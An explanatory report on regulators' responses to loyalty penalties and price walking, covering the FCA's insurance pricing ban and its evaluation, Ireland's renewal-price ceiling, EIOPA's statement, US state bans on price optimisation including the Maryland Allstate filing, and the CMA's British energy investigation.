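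Firms with several brands may also be able to get around the ban by what Chan and colleagues call brand cycling. An insurer prices one brand cheaply until it has many customers, then raises that brand's price for everyone. This stays within the ceiling because existing customers pay no more than a newcomer would. Few newcomers will join at the higher price, so the insurer attracts them with a different brand. With tiered pricing, it could instead rename its current policy "Silver" or "Gold" and offer newcomers a cheaper "Bronze" version with less cover.

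The number of basic "essentials" car policies on the comparison website Go.Compare almost tripled after the ban. This could be a sign of tiered pricing, but household costs were also rising and more people may have wanted cheap cover. The FCA judges such strategies case by case.

### Did customers pay less overall?

Ending price walking could shift money from new customers to existing ones without lowering average prices. The FCA had forecast that average prices would fall because insurers would compete harder. This forecast was difficult to test because the ban applied to every insurer on the same day and prices were changing for other reasons. Average premiums fell by between 6% and 12% in the first quarter of 2022, depending on the product, and then rose again. Repairs and property damage accounted for 65% of the increase in motor claims costs, according to HFW.

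Chan and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. The ban applied to every insurer, so they compared groups of policies by how heavily firms had price-walked them beforehand. If the ban lowered prices, prices should have fallen most, or risen least, in the groups with the most price walking.

The method is set out in the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025). Policies belonged to the same group if they had the same insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group, the FCA used data from 2021 to estimate how much the margin rose with each year of tenure, after allowing for the customer's age, area and product. If w stands for that yearly rise, the equation for the price of each policy is:

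price = group + month + β × w × after + error

The group term accounts for lasting differences in price between groups, and the month term accounts for anything that moves all prices together, such as inflation. "After" equals 1 for policies starting on or after 1 January 2022 and 0 for earlier ones. β measures how much more prices changed after the ban in groups with more price walking.

Suppose that before the ban, the margin rose by 4 percentage points a year in one group (w = 0.04) and not at all in another, and the average price in both was £400. After the ban, the average is £440 in the first group and £450 in the second. The price-walked group has become £10 cheaper relative to the other, so β is −£10 divided by 0.04, or −£250.

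The FCA estimated β for motor insurance at −£247 and multiplied this by the fall in average price walking, about 2.7 percentage points of margin per year of tenure. This gives a saving of £6.63 per policy, or a little over 1% of the average motor price, with a 95% confidence interval from £0.68 to £12.59.

The evaluation found no statistically significant effect on average prices for any of the three types of home insurance. Chan and colleagues suggest that weaker competition may be one reason, since the ten largest insurers held about 80% of the home market, compared with 65% of the motor market. The effect may also have been too small for their method to detect.

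### How reliable is the motor estimate?

The design is valid only if, without the ban, prices in heavily and lightly price-walked groups would have moved in parallel. They did so before 2022, which is reassuring, but policies in the two sets of groups were sold differently. In the half of groups with more price walking, 42% of policies came through comparison websites and 28% directly from the insurer. In the other half, the figures were 5% and 62%. If rising costs affected prices on comparison websites differently from prices for direct sales, the estimated effect of the ban would wrongly include that difference.

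The design also assumes that the ban did not affect prices in groups with no price walking. An insurer that lost income from loyal customers in one group might have raised prices in another. The first group would then look cheaper by comparison, even if customers as a whole had saved nothing. The FCA acknowledges that it cannot be fully confident in this assumption. Many firms also changed their pricing before the ban began, which could instead make its measured effect too small.

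The result is sensitive to how the FCA handled the data. Its main estimate leaves out unusually high and low prices. When the FCA keeps all the records, or adds customers' characteristics to the equation, the estimate shrinks by about a third and is no longer statistically significant. All five of the FCA's estimates for motor insurance as a whole point to lower prices, but only the main one is significant. The main estimate's confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each group's amount of price walking as known when it is an estimate.

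In the annex, the FCA analysed new motor customers separately. In the groups with the most price walking, their prices fell relative to those in other groups, and by more than existing customers' prices did. This is hard to reconcile with the FCA's account, in which existing customers gained and newcomers lost their cheapest deals. On that account, new customers' prices should have risen most in those groups. Competition for new customers may have become fiercer there, or prices on comparison websites may have been following a different trend. Chan and colleagues left these estimates out of the main report because they are difficult to interpret. The ban may have lowered motor prices slightly, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that price walking declined.

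### The £1.6 billion estimate and the £4.2 billion forecast

Britons hold about 27.9 million motor policies, so a saving of £6.63 on each comes to £185 million a year. Over ten years, with later savings discounted at 3.5% a year, the total is about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The fairer comparison is with the £2.5 billion the FCA had forecast for motor insurance. Its full forecast of £4.2 billion also included £1.7 billion for home insurance, where the evaluation found no significant effect. The £1.6 billion estimate assumes that the effect measured over 27 months lasts unchanged for a decade.

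A lower price benefits customers less if it comes with reduced cover. Average claims payouts were broadly stable, and cover limits on home policies mostly rose. But the compulsory excess on motor policies, the part of each claim that customers must pay themselves, also rose. Chan and colleagues could not determine whether the reforms improved or reduced quality overall.

The FCA had also expected savings of £1.0 billion to £1.1 billion over ten years from less unnecessary switching and easier cancellation of auto-renewal, but the evaluation did not measure these savings. It found that between 2020 and 2022 long-standing customers became less likely to leave their insurer, and newer customers slightly more likely. The share of all customers leaving each year went from 26% to 25% in home insurance and from 39% to 40% in motor. Automatic renewal became more common despite the new rules, rising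 from 54% to 70% of home policies.

Ongoing compliance with the reforms cost firms more than the FCA had expected. Small firms reported average yearly costs of £0.8 million, against a forecast of £0.3 million, and large firms reported £1.2 million, against a forecast of £0.7 million. But only 11 firms supplied figures, and those with high costs may have been more willing to respond.

The evaluation does not establish who gained and who lost. Those who gained may have been vulnerable people or wealthy people who did not bother to shop around, and those who lost may have been bargain hunters or people short of money. Chan and colleagues treated this question as out of scope because they had data on policies, not on customers' characteristics. But the firms had supplied customers' dates of birth and postcodes, which the FCA had used in its market study to compare age groups and deprived areas,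 so the FCA could have repeated at least that comparison.

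## Ireland: a ban that keeps discounts for new customers

The Central Bank of Ireland, which regulates the country's insurers, banned price walking in home and motor insurance six months after the FCA did, but set a looser limit on renewal prices. Insurers can still charge new customers less than renewing customers, but from the second renewal onwards they cannot charge a customer more than they would for a first renewal.

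### The three-phase review

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing in the Private Car and Home Insurance Markets* (2021) covers 11 insurers and intermediaries with more than 90% of active policies. In the first phase, staff studied over 2,000 documents and carried out 44 inspections. Some firms did not recognise or acknowledge that they charged similar customers different prices for reasons other than risk and cost. In September 2020 the Central Bank told insurers' boards to take responsibility for how these practices affected customers. Any firm that denied using them had to document its reasons and get its board to agree.

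In the second phase, the Central Bank collected almost 11 million records, covering every home and car policy the firms wrote from 2017 to 2019, whereas the FCA had used a sample. The Central Bank also surveyed 5,466 policyholders and linked their answers to the policy records. The third phase produced the conclusions and proposals of July 2021.

The review's main measure is the price of a policy divided by the insurer's estimate of its full cost, including claims, expenses, commission and reinsurance. At a ratio of 1, the price equals the expected cost, and a ratio of 1.25 means a margin of 20% of the price. The FCA deducted only claims when it calculated margins, so the two countries' margins are not directly comparable. The Central Bank checked that the cost estimates included the right components, but it did not validate the models that produced them.

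### How large the penalty was

Home insurance customers renewing for the first time paid 1.02 times their expected cost on average, and those who had stayed nine years or more paid 1.35 times. Two customers with an expected cost of €350 each would pay €357 and €473, a gap of 32%. In car insurance the ratios were 1.09 and 1.25, and the Central Bank put the gap at 14%. Two drivers with an expected cost of €700 each would pay €763 and €875.

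Both gaps are measured from the first renewal. New customers paid even less, at 0.89 times expected cost for home insurance and 0.98 times for car insurance. Relative to cost, customers who had stayed nine years or more paid about 52% more than new customers for home insurance and 28% more for car insurance.

Many drivers could not have noticed that they were paying a loyalty penalty, because average car premiums stayed roughly flat from the fourth year onwards while the expected cost of insuring these customers kept falling. Survey respondents tended to think their insurer was treating them fairly if the renewal price matched the previous year's.

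The review's technical annex, also titled *Review of Differential Pricing in the Private Car and Home Insurance Markets* (2021), separates tenure from other influences with a regression on policies from 2019:

log(price ÷ expected cost) = α + β × tenure + other features + error

As in the FCA's model, each tenure has its own β. The other features include the customer's age, past claims, region and insurer. The comparison group is customers renewing for the first time. For home policies sold through intermediaries, β is 0.290 for customers with a tenure of nine years or more. Because the equation uses logarithms, their ratio was e^0.290, or about 1.34, times that of similar customers at first renewal.

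| Difference from first renewal | New customer | Three years | Nine years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, bought directly | −10% | +8% | +19% |
| Car, through an intermediary | −7% | +3% | +15% |
| Home, bought directly | −15% | +9% | +19% |
| Home, through an intermediary | −16% | +13% | +34% |

Tenure was more strongly associated with the ratio than any other feature in the model. Renewing without challenge or negotiation, which the annex counts as automatic renewal, did not add to the penalty. Among customers who bought directly, those who renewed this way paid 1% to 2% less relative to cost than other renewing customers.

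### Who paid it

Older people were the most exposed because they stayed longest. But when the Central Bank compared people who had stayed equally long, age made much less difference, and older people in the survey were slightly less likely to pay a high ratio.

In home insurance, households with incomes of at least €110,000 were 9 percentage points more likely to be in the top quarter of ratios than those with incomes under €40,000. People who said they had no time or energy to shop around were 2 percentage points more likely than others to be in that quarter. Education and financial sophistication made no clear difference. The Central Bank found no evidence that the practices specifically harmed vulnerable customers. In Britain, however, the FCA had found that people on lower incomes paid higher margins for combined home cover.

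The Irish comparisons hold tenure constant, so they would miss a group that paid more only because it stayed longer. The Central Bank did find that neither income nor education predicted who renewed. But that check only separates new customers from renewing ones, so it cannot show whether people on low incomes were more likely to stay for nine years.

### The rule of 1 July 2022

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank (Supervision and Enforcement) Act 2013 (Section 48(1)) (Insurance Requirements) Regulations* (2022) ban insurers from charging a customer more at later renewals than the equivalent first renewal price, which is what the insurer would charge the same customer if they were now renewing for the first time. To calculate that price, the insurer must assume that the customer pays by the same method as now and uses the channel through which they last renewed. The customer's price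 can still go up if their risk rises, claims become more expensive or the insurer raises its rates generally, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Insurance Regulations 2022 Q&A* (2022).

Like the British rules, the regulations forbid insurers from systematically discriminating by tenure when they calculate the ceiling. The prices an insurer calculates must also not systematically exceed those it offers at real first renewals. Each firm must review its pricing every year and check whether its models produce prices that rise with tenure. It keeps a written record but sends it to the Central Bank only on request.

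The Central Bank had considered simply telling customers more about price walking, but doubted that this would protect them as pricing methods became more advanced. It kept discounts for new customers so that people who shop around could still benefit.

### The two ceilings compared

Suppose a customer's risk and cost never change, and their insurer would charge £300 to new customers, £360 at the first renewal and £400 at the second. The British rule caps both renewals at £300. The Irish rule does not limit the first renewal and caps the second at £360. Over three years the customer pays £1,060 without a rule, £1,020 under the Irish rule and £900 under the British one.

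These totals assume the insurer does not change its other prices, but it probably would. If it still wanted to collect £1,060 from each customer who stays three years, it could charge about £353 every year under the British rule. Under the Irish rule, it could keep the £300 offer and charge £380 at each renewal. Someone who switches every year among insurers with these prices would pay £300 a year under the Irish rule and about £353 under the British one. Someone who stays ten years would pay £3,720 under the Irish rule and about £3,533 under the British one.

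The British ceiling helps people who never switch more than the Irish one does, but it discourages introductory discounts, and new home insurance customers paid more after the British ban. The Irish ceiling preserves the reward for switching and gives insurers a cheaper way to win customers from rivals, but it allows a lasting price gap between new customers and everyone else. It stops price walking after the first renewal but still allows what the CMA calls a price jump when the introductory deal ends.

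An Irish insurer could charge £400 at the first renewal and keep charging £400 after that. Competition makes this risky, because customers are most likely to leave at their first renewal. In the Irish data, 40% of new car customers and 32% of new home customers did not renew, compared with 13% of those who had stayed nine years or more. The Irish rule ties the price for the customers least likely to leave to the price for a group much more likely to leave. This should protect them to some extent if the insurer cannot tell at the first renewal who is likely to stay. If it can, it could charge those people more from that renewal onwards, and neither they nor the regulator would see their prices rise with tenure.

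### What the 2023 follow-up found

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations in the Private Car and Home Insurance* (2023) uses data from the same firms for October to December 2022. On average, customers at every tenure paid less than their equivalent first renewal price, by 1% to 5% for home insurance and 2% to 6% for car insurance. The Central Bank saw similar results at each firm and concluded that all of them were complying. These results are good evidence that the firms generally followed the rule, but averages can't show whether some customers paid more than their equivalent first renewal price.

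The follow-up also compares prices with expected costs, as the first review did:

| Average price ÷ expected cost | Home, 2017–2019 | Home, late 2022 | Car, 2017–2019 | Car, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| First renewal | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Second renewal | 1.08 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Nine years or more | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The price gap between customers at their first renewal and those who had stayed nine years or more fell from 32% to 9% for home insurance and from about 14% to 1% for car insurance. The Central Bank says that customers who stay "no longer pay a loyalty penalty", but it is comparing them with customers at their first renewal. The rule still allows insurers to charge new customers less, and customers who had stayed nine years or more paid 20% more than new customers for home insurance and 9% more for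 car insurance, relative to cost.

The home ratio still rose from 0.94 at the second renewal to 1.08 at nine years or more. The Central Bank discussed such patterns with firms and accepted that they came from differences in customer mix, sales channels and how firms model risk. The FCA accepted similar explanations in Britain. The Central Bank does not say how much of the rise each factor explains, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

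The follow-up cannot show whether the ban raised or lowered average prices. It reports ratios, which can fall because prices fall or because insurers' cost estimates rise. The ban applied to every insurer on the same day, and the Central Bank did not compare more affected policies with less affected ones, a comparison the FCA's economists later made. The follow-up's "before" figures were at least three years old, and car insurance ratios were already falling between 2017 and 2019.

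The car figures are consistent with a shift in cost from long-standing customers to new ones, whose ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.05. The Central Bank concluded that the rules had "not caused any unintended consequences", but the follow-up does not estimate whether the ban raised prices for new customers, which would be the most obvious side effect.

The share of customers who changed insurer rose from 18.3% in the first half of 2022 to 21.1% in the second half, after the ban began. The Central Bank warned that the rise might be seasonal.

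According to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' briefings, the Central Bank has since included the price walking rules in its new Consumer Protection Regulations. The regulations also require customers to opt in to renewal for certain types of insurance. The follow-up had proposed this for travel, gadget, dental and pet insurance, where people may no longer need the cover.

### The European statement of March 2023

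On 16 March 2023 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors in the European Union, published its position on price walking. EIOPA's *Supervisory statement on differential pricing practices in non-life insurance lines of business* (2023) covers all non-life insurance, not just home and motor. It gives three examples of price walking that it considers unfair:

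- repeatedly raising a customer's renewal price because they are unlikely to shop around;
- repeatedly raising it because they are not very sensitive to price;
- steering someone to a policy with a very low first price, then imposing sudden, large and repeated increases unrelated to risk or cost.

EIOPA added the word "repeatedly" late. Its *Feedback Statement* (2023), which responds to the public consultation, explains that the word puts more focus on the second and later renewals and leaves room for discounts that attract new customers. The Irish rule draws a similar line, but it compares two prices, whereas EIOPA's first two examples depend on why the insurer raised the price. To apply them, a supervisor would need to know what the insurer's model predicts about the customer and how that prediction affects the price.

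The statement suggests that insurers should monitor the same ratio of price to expected cost that the Central Bank used. It applies whether or not an insurer uses AI. It also says that firms with complex algorithms should be able to explain how the algorithms affect prices.

The statement, which is addressed to national supervisors, has limited legal weight. EIOPA says it creates no new requirements and imposes no obligations on supervisors or the market. It interprets existing law, mainly the Insurance Distribution Directive, which requires firms to act honestly, fairly and professionally in their customers' best interests. Related rules require an insurer to decide which customers a product is meant for and to make sure it does not harm them. EIOPA argues that price walking breaks those rules because it does not fit the needs of any group of customers.

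The trade body Insurance Europe objected that supervisors would be interfering in insurers' commercial decisions, according to Mondaq. EIOPA replied that it was assessing whether pricing practices led to unfair outcomes, not setting prices. A few respondents to the consultation argued that customers could already find cheaper policies by shopping around, but EIOPA pointed out that some of these practices work because the customers they target do not shop around. If an insurer ignores EIOPA's statement, its national supervisor can act only under the directive and national law.

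## United States car insurance: checking the pricing model itself

American regulators have a better chance than European supervisors of finding out what an insurer's pricing model predicts about a customer, because American insurers must file their pricing methods with regulators. Each state regulates its own insurance market, so a car insurer files a rating plan in each state where it operates. The plan lists the features the insurer uses to set prices, such as a driver's age, area and car, and the number by which each one multiplies a base price. Some states must approve the plan before the insurer can use it, while others let the insurer use it once it is filed.

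Almost every state forbids rates that are "inadequate, excessive or unfairly discriminatory", according to the *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC brings together the state regulators and drafts model laws for them. Under its model wording, price differences are unfair if they "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". An insurer can therefore charge young drivers more because they have more accidents, but not because they compare fewer quotes.

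### How price optimisation came to notice

American insurers have never charged exactly what their cost estimates imply. Actuaries calculate an indicated rate, which covers expected claims, expenses and a reasonable profit. Managers then choose the rate to charge, and they have long considered how close they can get to the indicated rate without losing too many customers. They used to judge this for broad groups, such as everyone in one area. In price optimisation, insurers use a model to adjust a price for how likely the customer is to accept it, much as British insurers did with their renewal models.

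In 2013 Earnix, which sells pricing software, surveyed 73 major insurers. Of those with more than $1 billion in premiums, 45% used some form of price optimisation, yet regulators had received few filings that mentioned it. That August, the Consumer Federation of America (2014), an advocacy group, asked state regulators to investigate and prohibit the practice.

Maryland acted first, on 31 October 2014, when its regulator banned insurers from varying rates for reasons other than risk of loss. The law firm Carlton Fields' note *Maryland Insurance Administration Prohibits Use of Price Optimization* lists a customer's willingness to pay more than other policyholders among the forbidden reasons. Insurers had two months to file plans to stop. The regulator did not yet know how widespread the practice was, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Insurers Using ‘Price Optimization’ Ordered to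 File Corrective Action Plan* (2014). When setting rates, some insurers considered whether a customer had ever complained, and the Consumer Federation of America quoted the regulator's warning that customers who didn't complain would pay more for the same risk.

Other states wrote their own definitions. Ohio's regulator described price optimisation as charging each customer "the highest price that the market will bear", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Ohio bans insurer use of price optimization* (2015). The Indiana Department of Insurance's *Bulletin 219 Price Optimization* (2015) also covers predicting which customers will accept higher rates without switching insurers. Insurance Journal's *Missouri Joins Other States in Barring Insurers’ Use of Price Optimization* (2016) reported that when Missouri barred the practice in January 2016, its regulator warned that older people were most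 at risk because they tend to be more loyal.

The NAIC's task force of actuarial experts decided not to recommend a single definition, because companies used the term for so many activities. Instead, it listed four practices that it considered unfairly discriminatory, whatever an insurer calls them. Insurers should not base prices on:

- how strongly a customer's demand responds to price;
- how likely the customer is to shop around;
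- how likely an individual customer is to stay, which the industry calls retention;
- how likely the customer is to ask questions or complain.

The task force also recommended that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same cover. It allowed temporary exceptions for caps, which phase in a large price change over several renewals.

Insurers' representatives argued that price optimisation could keep prices steadier, which would help people who do not want to shop around every year. The two sides also disagreed about whether poorer drivers would pay more. In an industry poll, 68% of people with incomes under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, compared with 61% of those above $100,000. But another survey found that 21% of households with incomes under $20,000 had shopped for car insurance in the past year, compared with 26% of those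 on $100,000 or more. Both results can be true, because someone can compare prices carefully when buying a policy and then renew it for years without looking again. The second survey is more relevant to a loyalty penalty, and it shows only a small difference between income groups.

### The Allstate filing in Maryland

In 2013 the insurer Allstate asked Maryland to approve new car insurance rates. Under its latest risk model, nearly all of its 93,000 customers there were paying too much or too little, some by thousands of dollars. Allstate feared that sudden changes would drive customers away, so it proposed to move prices only part of the way to the new rates. A retention model would help decide how far each customer's price moved. Maryland rejected the plan in May 2014, and it never took effect there.

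The regulators had asked for more detail than Allstate first provided, so the public file contained a record for each of 92,792 policies. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed these records with the consumer group Consumer Reports. Each record listed three prices for six months of cover: the current premium, the premium the new risk model indicated, and the premium Allstate proposed to charge. It also listed the area and the oldest driver's age and gender.

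In a separate article on the method, The Markup (2020) explains how the reporters reconstructed the price changes. They began with a regression:

proposed price = −$34.51 + 0.94 × current price + 0.12 × indicated price + error

If two customers had the same indicated price but one was already paying $100 more, the equation predicts that Allstate would charge that customer $94 more. A $100 difference in indicated price changes the prediction by only $12. This is unsurprising in a plan designed to move prices slowly. But the equation fitted badly for customers facing increases of more than 9.5%, all of whom were already paying at least $1,883.97, so the reporters divided the customers into three groups.

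| Group | Policies | Change indicated by risk | Change Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease or no change | 48,700 | Median cut of $150.04 | Median cut of $1.92, never above 0.5% |
| Small increase | 42,191 | Median rise of 21.8% | Rise of up to 5% |
| Large increase | 1,831 | Rise, mostly of $381 or more | Rise of 9.5% to 20% |

To find out what separated the groups, the reporters fitted a decision tree, which sorts cases using a few yes-or-no questions. Among customers due a rise of at least $381, the tree predicted a large increase for those paying more than $1,883.97 and a small one for the rest. On policies held back for testing, it chose the right group 99.69% of the time, but sorting customers only by whether they were due a rise or a cut would have been about 98% accurate. Stronger evidence for the tree is that it identified 356 of the 366 test customers with large increases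 and wrongly added only seven. The rule was still an approximation, since 200 customers in the full data met both conditions but would have had increases of only about 5%.

For example, two 32-year-old men in the same county were paying Allstate $2,617 and $814. Both prices would have had to rise by about 22% to reach their indicated levels. Allstate proposed to raise the first man's price by 20% and the second man's by 4.8%. Maryland's regulator objected that Allstate was not limiting increases equally for customers with similar risks.

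The customers facing large increases, whom The Markup called a "suckers list", were paying too little for their risk. The first man would have ended up paying about 99% of his indicated price and the second 86%. This ratio of price to indicated price resembles the Irish ratio of price to expected cost, and the customers due a cut fared much worse on it. One of them was paying $6,150 when the indicated price from the risk model was $1,796. Allstate proposed to cut that by $5.83, which would have left it at 3.4 times the indicated price. The withheld cuts came to more than $10.5 million over six months. Drivers aged 63 and over made up 26% of the customers due a cut but only 19% of all customers.

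The records did not include how long each person had been with Allstate, so the analysis cannot establish that long-standing customers paid more. The reporters also did not have the retention model, so they inferred from the prices that it treated a high current premium as a sign that the customer would tolerate paying more. However, Allstate's list of the model's inputs includes the customer's current premium, number of renewals and last three price changes.

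The reporters sent Allstate their statistics and code. The company declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistics. It said that its rating plans complied with state law and that the proposal aimed to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices". It also called the reporting misleading because Maryland customers never paid these prices. This does limit the findings, which concern a proposal in one state, and Allstate varied its models between states. Allstate insisted that it had withdrawn the plan, but Maryland said the company did so only after receiving the rejection letter.

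### When a permitted factor stands in for a forbidden one

Allstate told Georgia's regulators that they should approve a similar plan because state law permitted every variable in it. Georgia rejected the plan in 2019. Louisiana's insurance department also refused to let Allstate use the method. Its chief actuary, Rich Piazza, objected less to the variables than to Allstate's plan to use them to charge customers more if they were unlikely to leave.

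An insurer can charge drivers more for being unlikely to switch even if its rating plan contains no retention model. Suppose the indicated premium is $1,000 for drivers in their forties and $800 for drivers over 65. The insurer charges the younger group $1,000 but charges the older group $900 because it knows they rarely switch. The plan mentions only age, and everyone over 65 with the same risk profile pays the same price. Age has become a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for unwillingness to switch.

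A regulator can catch this by comparing the $900 price with the indicated price of $800 and asking the insurer to explain the difference. But the NAIC's task force would allow a price between the current and indicated prices if the insurer has reasonable, cost-related grounds. If drivers over 65 currently pay $950, a cut to $900 would qualify on those grounds. An insurer could therefore phase in cuts more slowly for groups that rarely switch than for groups that often do, and each decision might look reasonable by itself.

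Combining ordinary variables can also produce something close to an individual price. According to The Markup, the Consumer Federation of America found that an Allstate filing in Wisconsin used postcode, years of previous insurance, and the oldest person's birthdate and gender to create nearly 100,000 segments. In Maryland, the table of multipliers was 1,101 pages long. The NAIC's task force advised against groups too small to give reliable statistics, but it accepted having many groups if the differences between them reflected cost.

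A loyalty penalty can even arise because a pricing plan leaves out a factor. If long-standing customers cost less to insure, as in Britain and Ireland, an American insurer that ignored tenure could earn a higher margin on them without using any forbidden input.

### Banning an input or comparing outcomes

The British and Irish ceilings compare two prices, whatever the insurer's reasons for setting them. The American state bans forbid insurers from charging customers more because they are unlikely to shop around, so they apply to new customers too. A British insurer can earn a higher margin on newcomers who choose it for its brand, as long as it does not charge them more when they renew. The state bans would prohibit that margin if the insurer charged it because those newcomers were unlikely to shop around.

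The American approach can also stop a bad plan before any customer is charged under it, but it requires regulators to find out why an insurer chose its prices. Piazza said of insurers' models that "we don't even know half the models' names", and the NAIC's task force acknowledged that regulators lacked the data to check most of them independently. New Mexico approved an Allstate filing without reviewing it. Regulators in Nevada and West Virginia knew of no retention model in use there, though Allstate said it was using one in both states.

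By early 2020, at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had publicly prohibited price optimisation. But Consumer Reports (2020) warned state regulators that ten states had adopted Allstate plans with retention models. The Markup's list of ten includes Missouri, which had announced its ban four years earlier. The regulator had either missed the model or not considered it price optimisation.

A state's approval can also make it harder for customers to challenge a price later. When customers in California sued another insurer, Farmers, for allegedly overcharging its long-standing customers, Farmers replied that they could not sue over increases the state had approved. It later agreed to settle. In a California case against Allstate, the plaintiffs alleged that it had overcharged loyal customers by $1 billion. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers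 $1 Billion* (2022) reports that the parties had agreed to mediation.

States can use both approaches. One option in the NAIC's white paper is to make insurers disclose any difference between the prices they propose for new and existing customers with the same risk profile. Another is a chart of expected claims as a share of price across all customers, before and after a pricing change. If the spread widens, some customers may be subsidising others more than before. Maryland had obtained similar evidence by asking Allstate for each customer's current, indicated and proposed premiums. A regulator could use those figures to see who would overpay, without having to understand the retention model.

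The white paper contains no estimate of how much more loyal drivers were paying, so it gave states no baseline for judging whether their bans worked. The FCA had such a baseline when it evaluated the British ban.

### Reviewing machine-learning models

A regulator can work out a customer's price from a traditional rating plan by looking up a few multipliers in a table. A machine-learning model may have no such table, and retraining can change its prices. The lawyer Scott Kosnoff says in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* that insurers now use AI for pricing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and claims.

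Twelve states began testing a standard questionnaire on insurers' AI in March 2026. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a guide from the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes the questionnaire's four parts, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind its models. Meeting papers from the NAIC (2026) show that most of the states selected one to ten insurers. Some states asked the questions during formal examinations, and officials in Pennsylvania and Iowa said they would keep the answers confidential. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to get data like the Maryland file from these reviews. The NAIC later renamed the questionnaire the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Supplement and aimed to adopt it at its autumn 2026 meeting.

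At a March 2026 meeting, the NAIC's Dorothy Andrews advised regulators to keep monitoring models after approving them, because their behaviour can drift. She also recommended looking for proxy variables when testing for bias against legally protected groups, but a model could pass such a test and still charge more to people who rarely switch. A question the NAIC suggested in 2015, about what the model is designed to maximise or minimise and within what limits, is better suited to finding a loyalty penalty. If the answer is profit or retention, the regulator has reason to examine the prices even when every input is permitted.

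Some states want to go further. Connecticut has proposed continuous testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and a way to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). But in March 2026 the White House made a non-binding recommendation that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, while leaving states free to enforce general consumer protection laws. If Congress did so, the ban on unfairly discriminatory rates would be more likely to survive than state rules written specifically for AI, because it applies whether or not an insurer uses AI.

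## British energy: a ban on deals for new customers only

Regulators needed insurers' own records to find a loyalty penalty, because each customer's risk affects the price. In British household energy, outsiders can see much of the penalty in published tariffs. Gas and electricity are the same whoever sells them. Two similar homes in the same region that pay in the same way also cost about the same to supply, so risk doesn't explain why a supplier would charge one of them much more.

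### What the 2016 investigation compared

A household that has not chosen a deal pays its supplier's standard variable tariff, or default tariff. This tariff has no end date, and the supplier can change the price at a month's notice. People who choose a deal usually get a fixed price for a year or two, then move to the default tariff unless they choose again. Energy customers face a price jump when a deal ends but no price walking, because someone whose deal ended last month pays the same default price as someone who has stayed for 15 years.

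The CMA investigated the market from 2014 to 2016, when six large suppliers served about 87% of households. Around 70% of their customers were on default tariffs. The CMA calculated how much these suppliers' customers could have saved between early 2012 and mid-2015 by moving to a cheaper deal, after any exit fee. The CMA's *Energy final report summary* gives these averages for people who bought gas and electricity together:

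| Tariff and payment method | Saving per year | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|
| Default, direct debit | £205 | 16% |
| Default, paying each bill on receipt | £245 | 23% |
| Default, prepayment meter | £70 | 8% |
| Chosen deal, all payment methods | £109 | 9% |

By mid-2015, the saving for default customers without prepayment meters had reached about £330 a year.

These savings reflect more than the loyalty penalty. They assume that customers would change supplier, and that those without a prepayment meter would also change payment method. For people who paid on receipt of a bill, the saving falls from 23% to 15% if they keep paying that way. People who had already chosen a deal could also save money, so some of the gap came from differences between suppliers. Wholesale prices also fell from 2014, and default tariffs may have reflected energy that suppliers had bought earlier at higher prices.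 The CMA replied that competitive prices should follow current costs, as the cheapest deals did.

Other evidence suggests that default customers were paying for newcomers' discounts. A fixed price protects the customer from price rises, so it should cost more than a variable one, and it often did until about 2012. Several large suppliers told the CMA that they priced cheap deals on the assumption that some customers would later roll onto the default tariff, where margins were bigger. They argued that they could not offer their cheapest deals otherwise. The two-period model of Heidhues and colleagues works the same way.

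The evidence on vulnerable customers was clearer in energy than in insurance. Among households with incomes below £18,000, 20% had switched supplier in the previous three years, compared with 35% of those with incomes above £36,000. Excluding prepayment customers, poorer households and renters also could have saved more by switching, which means they were paying somewhat higher prices.

### The dispute over £1.4 billion

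The CMA's *Assessment of the impact of retail remedies on detriment* estimates that households were paying around £1.4 billion a year more than they would in a well-functioning market, rising to around £2 billion in 2015. This figure covers all of the large suppliers' household customers, including those on deals they had chosen, although people often cite it as the cost of customer loyalty.

To reach this figure, the CMA compared the large suppliers' average prices with those of the most competitive suppliers, after adjusting for a normal profit and for differences such as size and growth. It also used a second method, adding the large suppliers' excess profits (£303 million a year) to the cost of their inefficiency (£420 million), which gave about £720 million a year for a slightly earlier period. The CMA considered the two results similar after allowing for differences in period and accounting.

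The economist Stephen Littlechild, a former energy regulator, disagreed. Littlechild (2016) asked how overcharging could be £1.7 billion a year, the provisional estimate, when the large suppliers' total profits were about £1 billion. This is possible only if the estimate counts high costs as well as high profits. EDF, for example, charged the lowest average prices of the six large suppliers between 2012 and 2015, and by Littlechild's calculation it lost about £100 million a year on household supply from 2009 to 2014. Under the CMA's method, such a company could still count as overcharging, because a more efficient supplier would have charged less.

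*The CMA's assessment of customer detriment in the GB retail energy market* (Littlechild, 2017) shows how much the estimated overcharge depends on the choice of benchmark. When the CMA's predecessor investigated cement, it set the competitive price at the cost of the least efficient plant that the market needed. In the energy investigation, the CMA used the cost of the most efficient supplier. Littlechild illustrates the difference with 50 million customer accounts and an average price of £160 per account, excluding wholesale and network costs. If the least efficient supplier's cost is £150 per account, the cement method gives an overcharge of £10 per account, or £500 million in total. If the most efficient supplier's cost is £60, the energy method gives £100 per account, or £5 billion.

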